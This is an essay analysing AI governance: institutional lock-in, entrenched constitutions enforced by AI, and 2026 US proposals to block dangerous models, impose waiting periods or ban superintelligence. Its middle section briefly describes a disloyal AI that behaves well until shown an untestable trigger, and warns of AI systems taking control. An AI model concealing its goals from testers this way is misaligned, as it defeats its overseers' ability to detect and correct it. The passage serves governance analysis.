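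The rules can become more entrenched as well. MacAskill (2025) explains in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a group might at first secure only its own position and start to entrench particular laws later, without anyone having a long-term plan. Leaders facing rapid technological change would have ordinary reasons to begin. For example, widespread surveillance might help them stop someone from making a biological weapon. Once they had paid for the surveillance system, using it against their opponents would cost little more.

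A reader, Jacob Watts, objected that the example of the world government treats the leaders' motives as constant. Over ten years they might quarrel, lose interest or regret what they had done. MacAskill's essay on path-dependence partly answers this by arguing that power is useful whatever one values, so leaders who change their minds about policy will still want to keep power. That is a good reason to expect a ruling group to stay in power, but it doesn't show that the group will keep the same laws. The sequence therefore gives more reason to expect permanent rule by some group than to expect a permanent constitution.

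MacAskill hopes that people could use the same mechanism to gain time for reflection, through a short pause in AI development that governments can renew, or a one-year constitution that holds until they negotiate another. Watts answered that interim constitutions of growing length could themselves gradually lead to lock-in. Whether they do depends on whether people can really refuse each renewal. If a government can prevent its opponents from organising before the vote, the end of a constitution's term gives them no more choice than a permanent constitution would.

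### Do immortal things stay the same?

Hanson thinks people infer too much from the fact that AI systems need not die. In Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep altering it, and it "consistently rots", working less well over time. He also doubts that designers can separate an AI system's values from the rest of its thinking, which would be the simplest way to keep those values fixed.

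Firms are a weaker comparison than software, because a firm changes partly through new people who bring their own ideas, and it cannot restore its founder to check on them. An old program may stop working even if every bit is intact, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. A stored interpreter of a constitution would have a similar problem after a few centuries. It would need to learn a great deal before it could judge anything, and what it learned might change or mislead it. An institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that accepts complete stagnation.

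Removing all of an institution's rivals may itself cause the institution to change. Millidge argues in the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that when competition eases, the slack tends to produce drift. A company with competitors soon discovers that a department has stopped doing its job, but a world government might take much longer because it would have to rely on its own inspections.

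Those inspections may fail if the inspectors share a fault. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this problem in the discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' paper. He imagines a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that would supposedly produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason. The new design produces something else, so the civilisation ends up working against its values even though they haven't changed.

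Majority voting can correct errors in a computer's memory because errors in different copies are independent. It can't correct a mistake that every copy makes, just as Condorcet's theorem doesn't support trusting the majority when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Restoring the original system doesn't help either, because the original has the same flaw.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have different people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that one with enough time and an open mind would probably get things right. But a civilisation that is afraid of drift gives up its openness to new arguments. Finnveden also suggested that a very cautious civilisation could limit nearly all its AI systems to narrow jobs and let none of them do philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted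 it would work, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

Lock-in may still be possible despite Dai's objection, and it may be worse, because an institution could last for millions of years without doing what its founders wanted. Dai also thought feasibility was the wrong question. If the only reliable method of lock-in wasted 99 per cent of the future's potential value, he considered that loss more important than whether the method worked.

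### What researchers would still have to invent

The argument combines ordinary engineering with methods that do not yet exist.

| Task | What it requires | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a file intact | Error correction and distant backups | Yes |
| Keep a mind that can interpret the goal | An AI system that reliably understands what the founders meant, or a copied brain | No |
| Act on the goal for centuries | AI systems that keep a chosen goal while they learn | No |
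| Detect disloyalty | Tests that a system cannot see through, or tools that read its goals | Only in part |
| Enforce a treaty | Proof that another country's AI systems are loyal to it | No |

Tests alone can miss a disloyal system, because it could behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake. For example, it could wait until someone showed it the two prime factors of a famous large number. Multiplying two huge primes is easy, but finding them from their product may be practically impossible, so testers who did not already know the factors could not supply them. Forethought's version of the paper suggests watching a system closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, or reading its intentions directly.

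Finnveden and colleagues think their version of the alignment problem is easier than the general one, because the AI systems need only be about as capable as humans and have goals close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also use slow, expensive methods, since it could forbid anyone to build a faster rival. But it would have to become dominant first, perhaps by winning a race using AI systems it had built in a hurry. It might later rely on those same systems to check all the others.

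The paper warns that if the problem is not solved, AI systems with goals of their own might take control, and people could not vote them out either. Failure would not restore the older politics, in which rulers died and soldiers could be reluctant to obey.

### When no official can refuse

Older constitutions lasted partly because powerful people wanted them to. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, illustrates this with North and Weingast's account of England after 1688, where the settlement held because the main parties had reasons to comply with it. A constitution with perfectly loyal AI enforcers would not depend on such reasons, so it could continue even after everyone living under it had come to hate it.

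The US Constitution once required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail to free Joshua Glover, who had escaped from slavery in Missouri, and he reached Canada. Wisconsin's Supreme Court then declared the federal law on fugitive slaves unconstitutional. No amendment had authorised the rescue or the ruling. Robots that enforced the Constitution as written would have sent Glover back to Missouri, and nobody could have persuaded them to let him go.

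If nobody can disobey an institution, its rules have to include ways to change it. Forethought's version of the paper says it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Its enforcers would stop a coup but obey an amendment. This design relies more on the founders' foresight than older constitutions did, because people could disobey those, as Glover's rescuers did, without anyone in 1787 having foreseen the need.

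Someone must also decide who may undo the entrenchment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects that the board of the first project to build AGI would by default have the final say over any constitution for it, including how to amend it. AI companies already control their own models in this way. As Hall complains in Reason (2026), Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document it calls Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it at will. Entrenching such a document would protect it from the company, but wouldn't help anyone else if the company kept the sole right to amend it.

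An expiry date gives people a way out that does not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years, close to Jefferson's 19. Because AI may speed up events, the limit could be a certain amount of computation rather than a number of years. MacAskill cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

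Intelsat's interim agreements could end because governments were willing to replace them. If AI systems enforced an agreement, an expiry clause would work only if they stopped enforcing it on the expiry date. Their makers would have to get that right before anyone could see it tested.

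## Would entrenching AI safety institutions keep later choices open?

The AI safety laws that Americans debated in 2026 would depend on legislators, officials and judges, not on machines that never disobey. To protect later choice, such a law has to meet five conditions:

1. The act it forbids would destroy later choices. This was Holmes's reason for entrenching elections, since a majority that abolishes them leaves later majorities with little to decide.
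2. People can predict the pressure towards that act, as Ulysses could predict what the song would do to him.
3. The law binds rivals too. In the game with two developers, one developer's restraint left it worse off and did not stop the other.
4. A deliberate decision can undo the law, but momentary pressure cannot. Sweden's two votes with an election between them work this way, while El Salvador's assembly abolished its term limits within a day.
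5. The people it binds later keep a say in it. Jefferson's complaint about the dead ruling the living comes from the lack of one, and so does Seip's about politicians who bind others.

A law that fails one of these conditions can still be good policy, but its supporters need a reason for it other than protecting future choice.

All four proposals below meet the second condition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The pressure is growing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from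 AI, so a company that gave up this help would soon fall behind. The table compares the proposals on the other four conditions.

| Proposal | Would the forbidden act destroy later choices? | Does it bind rivals? | Is it safe from momentary pressure? | Do people bound later keep a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes, for the worst risks | Only those under US law | From Congress, mostly; from a president, no | Yes |
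| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Possibly | Only those under US law | The same | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Partly, since the definition is broad | Only those under US law, unless other countries join | The same | Yes, but with less evidence |
| International tools for pacing | They forbid nothing | They could | There is no rule to undo yet | It depends on who controls them |

### What it would take to undo an American law

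Nobody has proposed putting the block, the wait or the ban into the US Constitution. As ordinary federal laws, they would stay in force until a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president agreed to repeal them. Two-thirds of both houses could also repeal them without the president. A company could not escape such a law because of one bad quarter, but a country that had changed its mind could repeal it within a few years, which is roughly what the fourth condition calls for. However, a simple majority of senators can change the 60-vote rule first and then vote to repeal the law.

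The same obstacles make these laws hard to pass. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will still need President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Another thinks Republicans have seen the results of inaction and may cooperate.

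A president who disliked the law could make it ineffective without repealing it. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably dismiss the officials in charge and appoint others who never blocked a model. Either house of Congress could also hold up the agency's yearly funding.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei offers a partial remedy. He argues that a federal law should set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under these rules, if a president neglected the federal power, California could pass a stricter law and injured people could sue. Levy defended strong provinces for a similar reason, as a counterweight to the central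 government.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach. Their draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This is better than a permanent override because the states would get their powers back unless Congress acted again. But three years is a long time in AI. By Amodei's account, models went from barely writing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers in only four years.

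### A power to block dangerous models

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating the most powerful AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. If a developer trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, a qualified third party would have to test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The proposal would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

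By November he wanted the government to have a wider power. Stanton reports that he would let it stop a company from training a model or using the model internally, as well as from selling it. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, so that they could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

Some of the four risks fit the first condition better than others. People who lose control of an AI system may never regain it, and an engineered pandemic could kill many of the people who would have made later choices. A cyberattack on a bank might cost billions, but the country could still decide afterwards how to respond. Public safety is a good enough reason to block a model that would enable such an attack, as it is for grounding an unsafe aeroplane, but that reason isn't about protecting future choice.

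Blocking a model is also easier to reverse than releasing one. A company can release a blocked model later if new tests clear it, but it cannot recall a released model once other people have copied its weights.

The main objection is regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking this. A slowdown may well benefit the leading company, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

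The charge became more concrete in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

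Requiring a risk to be imminent causes the most trouble where the stakes are highest. A 2 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people means an expected 20,000 deaths, but an official might be unable to show that the disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Entrenchment generally carries this second risk, because the obstacles that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to improve if it proves weak.

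Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking for the wider power and for freedom for the states. Whether or not the criticism caused this, it helped that critics could read the bill while it could still be revised.

The episode is a good reason not to let one company write the law, but it does little to justify having no law. In the most familiar kind of capture, large firms support expensive rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei's November framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would therefore spare most small firms. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, companies can gain from a common rule that is also good for the public.

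A bigger weakness is that developers choose and pay their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing future business. The agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that later collapsed. An evaluator that failed a model could lose a client in the same way, even if its fee for that test was guaranteed. A regulator could remove most of this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and charging all developers for them.

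A president who controlled the agency could also abuse the power by blocking a critic's model and approving a friend's. Amodei's defined procedure would help if it required published reasons and let the company appeal to a court while the model stayed blocked. It would help less against a president who approved everything, because there may be no one with the right to challenge an approval in court. That is another reason to leave the states some power.

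### A wait before AI improves AI

Amodei's November essay also proposes a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Parekh says Amodei calls the company's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so they are not binding.

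The fear about using a new model for research is that AI could begin to improve itself faster than people can test it, and that people would be unable to stop it by the time they wanted to. Such use is not a disaster in itself, so a compulsory wait meets the first condition only if this fear is justified and the wait is long enough to make a difference.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year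 or two.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 50 when he should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the offered speed from 50 to 85. Even if AI began to improve itself and six more generations of models followed, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

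A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small for any new model to count as "significantly" stronger. The law would therefore have to compare each new model with the one the developer was using some months earlier, not just with the one before it.

The wording also determines which companies the rule favours. If the wait applies whenever a company's new model is much stronger than its previous one, the leader and its pursuers would all have to wait, and the leader would tend to keep its lead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the whole industry's frontier, as in Anthropic's version, a company that is catching up can use its new model at once. The second wording is harder to dismiss as regulatory capture because it puts the leader at a disadvantage.

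Companies in China would not have to wait under either wording. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and the year or two he hoped for would use up all of it. Amodei would respond with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against theft. These measures might slow Chinese developers, but would not require them to be careful. American law alone could provide a delay of a few months, but a longer one would probably need China's agreement.

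Any delay also postpones whatever good AI will do. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that safe AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. A delay of 126 days would lose about a third of 1 per cent of those benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about a third of a percentage point.

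This calculation favours a short delay, but it treats the people who benefit as interchangeable. Patients who die during the four months gain nothing from the century that follows. Governments could help such patients more by speeding up other stages of medical research. In his June essay, Amodei says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He recommends that regulators start preparing to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments.

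### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and to systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

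In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) describes the ban as permanent and says the bill is unlikely to pass. In an ordinary law, "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date. A later Congress could repeal the ban, and a president could appoint an agency head who interpreted the law's definition narrowly. The ban would be far easier to undo than Germany's Article 79(3).

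The second half of the definition meets the first condition almost automatically, since people whom an AI system has disempowered have no later choices to make. The first half is much broader, because a system could match people at a wide range of tasks without being able or inclined to take power from anyone. Some models already in use might fit that half of the definition. A narrower ban would be easier to justify as a way to protect future choice.

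The ban has the same difficulty with the third condition as the wait, but to a greater degree, because American companies would stop for good while others could continue. Sanders and Casar recognise this, and their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Until other countries agreed, the United States would be in a position like that of Tokugawa Japan, which gave up a technology that others went on improving. Supporters can reply that the United States would at least no longer be driving the race, and that its companies are the ones ahead.

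Opponents also object that the ban would fix a rule while people know very little. The ban-or-delay model gives some support to both sides, since it supports banning acts that risk an irreparable disaster but also supports rules that people can review later. A ban makes review harder because nobody could lawfully build the systems whose safety was in question. Researchers could still study weaker models and work on the theory of controlling stronger ones. The law could help them by stating what evidence would justify lifting the ban and who would judge that evidence.

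A permanent ban also gives up all of AI's future benefits, whereas a delay gives up only a few months of them. Protecting those benefits therefore can't justify a permanent ban. The justification has to be the danger to what people already have, including their lives and their power to govern themselves. That danger may be great enough, but it is much easier to justify banning superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.

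The bill's temporary pause ends when the agency is ready, so a president could shorten it by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving the agency unfinished. Neither would need a vote in Congress. A deadline after which Congress had to decide whether to continue the pause would prevent one person from controlling how long it lasts.

### Tools for slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask for a limit. It argues that the world may need "the option to buy time" and does not have it now. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

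If governments had a reliable way to check how much computing power each developer was using, and for what, they could agree to slow down or go on as before. Without one, each would suspect the others of cheating, and they might have no option but to keep racing. Of the four proposals, verification goes furthest towards meeting the third condition, because it would also cover foreign competitors, which American law cannot bind.

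No rule would require anyone to maintain the tools, so a government could easily abandon them by ending their funding in its next budget. If the tools worked well enough to show officials what every large data centre was doing, officials could also use that knowledge against political opponents or foreign businesses. Whether the tools meet the fifth condition therefore depends on who controls the inspections.

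The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows how an agreement built on such tools might be both firm and reversible. Inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons are not making any. A member can leave, but it must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members extended it indefinitely. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The notice period did not stop North Korea, but it gave other countries a warning.

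The treaty is also a warning about the fifth condition. It let five countries keep the weapons that the others gave up, and many of the others still resent this. An agreement between the United States and China to pace AI development could likewise protect the lead of two countries while binding everyone else. Other countries would have more reason to accept it if they had seats on the inspecting body and a share in the benefits.

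OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a less definite proposal on the day Amodei published his November essay. Parekh reports that they called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with developers raising the limits only as they prove their safeguards. They did not name anyone to enforce the limits. Without an enforcer, each company would have the same reason to race that Gan found under the White House accord.

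Amodei thinks competition between companies can help spread safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a good way to spread habits that recruits notice and admire. But he concedes that a single company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk, and recruiting will not prevent a company from defecting.

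### Pauses that end unless people renew them

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) tries to describe what all these measures should aim for. A viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the education of a teenager who does not yet know what she wants to do. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes a wide variety of possible futures and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them possible.

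Keeping choices open can conflict with protecting safeguards, since a society that can change anything can also abolish its safeguards. The two aims are compatible if only the safeguards are hard to change. This is close to Holmes's view of a constitution and has the same difficulty, because people disagree about which arrangements are safeguards and which are one side's policy. For example, MacAskill's idea of good collective deliberation is that better arguments win over time, but others might think this gives power to people who enjoy arguing.

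The short, renewable pause in AI development that MacAskill suggests does well on the fifth condition, because people who regret it only need to let it expire. It does worse on the fourth for the same reason. If the renewal vote takes place just as an impressive new model is ready, impatient governments can end the pause by doing nothing.

Suppose the pause needs renewing every year and each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. The pause then has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. If it had no expiry date, and legislators had a 5 per cent chance of repealing it in any year, it would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years. Which is better depends on whether ending too soon would be worse than lasting too long. Jefferson feared old laws that nobody could get rid of and would have chosen expiry, but someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe has reason to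 choose a pause without an expiry date.

Legislators could reduce this conflict by scheduling the renewal vote well before the pause expires. Strotz tentatively trusted people's decisions about dates a couple of years away. If governments had to vote a year ahead, they would be deciding about models that did not yet exist, and no company would have a finished product waiting for release. They could still end the pause, but they would have to decide while the temptation was some way off. An emergency clause could allow an earlier end if, for example, inspectors confirmed that another country was breaking the agreement.

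Repeated renewals could also turn a short pause into a permanent one. Watts had this worry about MacAskill's interim constitutions, and it is also the danger in what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. A pause on building AI does less to keep a government in power than a surveillance system does, but enforcing the pause may require some surveillance, so the inspectors' powers should expire with it.

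### Keeping governments able to act

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock want governments to put off most limits on AI for now but prepare to regulate it. That means requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting employees who disclose dangers, building up expertise in testing, and writing definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can. Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, because companies under pressure to move quickly spend too little on safety. They also reject strict early regulation, because nobody knows enough to say what it should forbid, and it may drive developers abroad.

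They expect these steps to cost taxpayers some money but to place almost no burden on companies. They also warn that governments that wait for unmistakable evidence before building this capacity will probably be too late. Their essay is the best answer to the objection that too little is known. A government that makes companies report what they find will know more in two years and have staff who can use that knowledge.

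Amodei, who supported laws of this kind for years, now thinks they "are not enough". In his June essay he agrees that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks and imposed pointless paperwork. But he argues that the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules, and cites evidence from one of Anthropic's models about the risk of cyberattacks. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Winter and Bullock also expect AI to need some regulation eventually.

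Preparation leaves every option formally open, but it does not make anyone use them. A president may ignore an agency's excellent information about a dangerous model. If officials can update definitions quickly, they can also weaken them quickly, as Anthropic could with the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislators could let the agency tighten a definition at once but require it to publish its reasons and wait some months before loosening one. The wait would sometimes delay a harmless model, so this rule is best kept for risks of irreversible harm.

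Some definitions are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to verify, much as anyone can count a president's terms, but it may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward developers for making models safer. These thresholds track the danger more closely, but Anthropic's experience shows how much people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Computing power could determine which models need testing, as in Amodei's June proposal, and the test results could then determine which to block.

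Some of what Winter and Bullock recommend would be worth entrenching even while AI's risks are poorly understood. Protection for employees who report dangers and a government right to see test results are useful whether AI turns out to be safer or more dangerous than people now expect. A company under pressure will predictably want to hide bad results, and a government cannot choose to act on results it never learns of. Opponents of stricter rules also have reason to support these measures, because the same reports could show that a limit was unnecessary.
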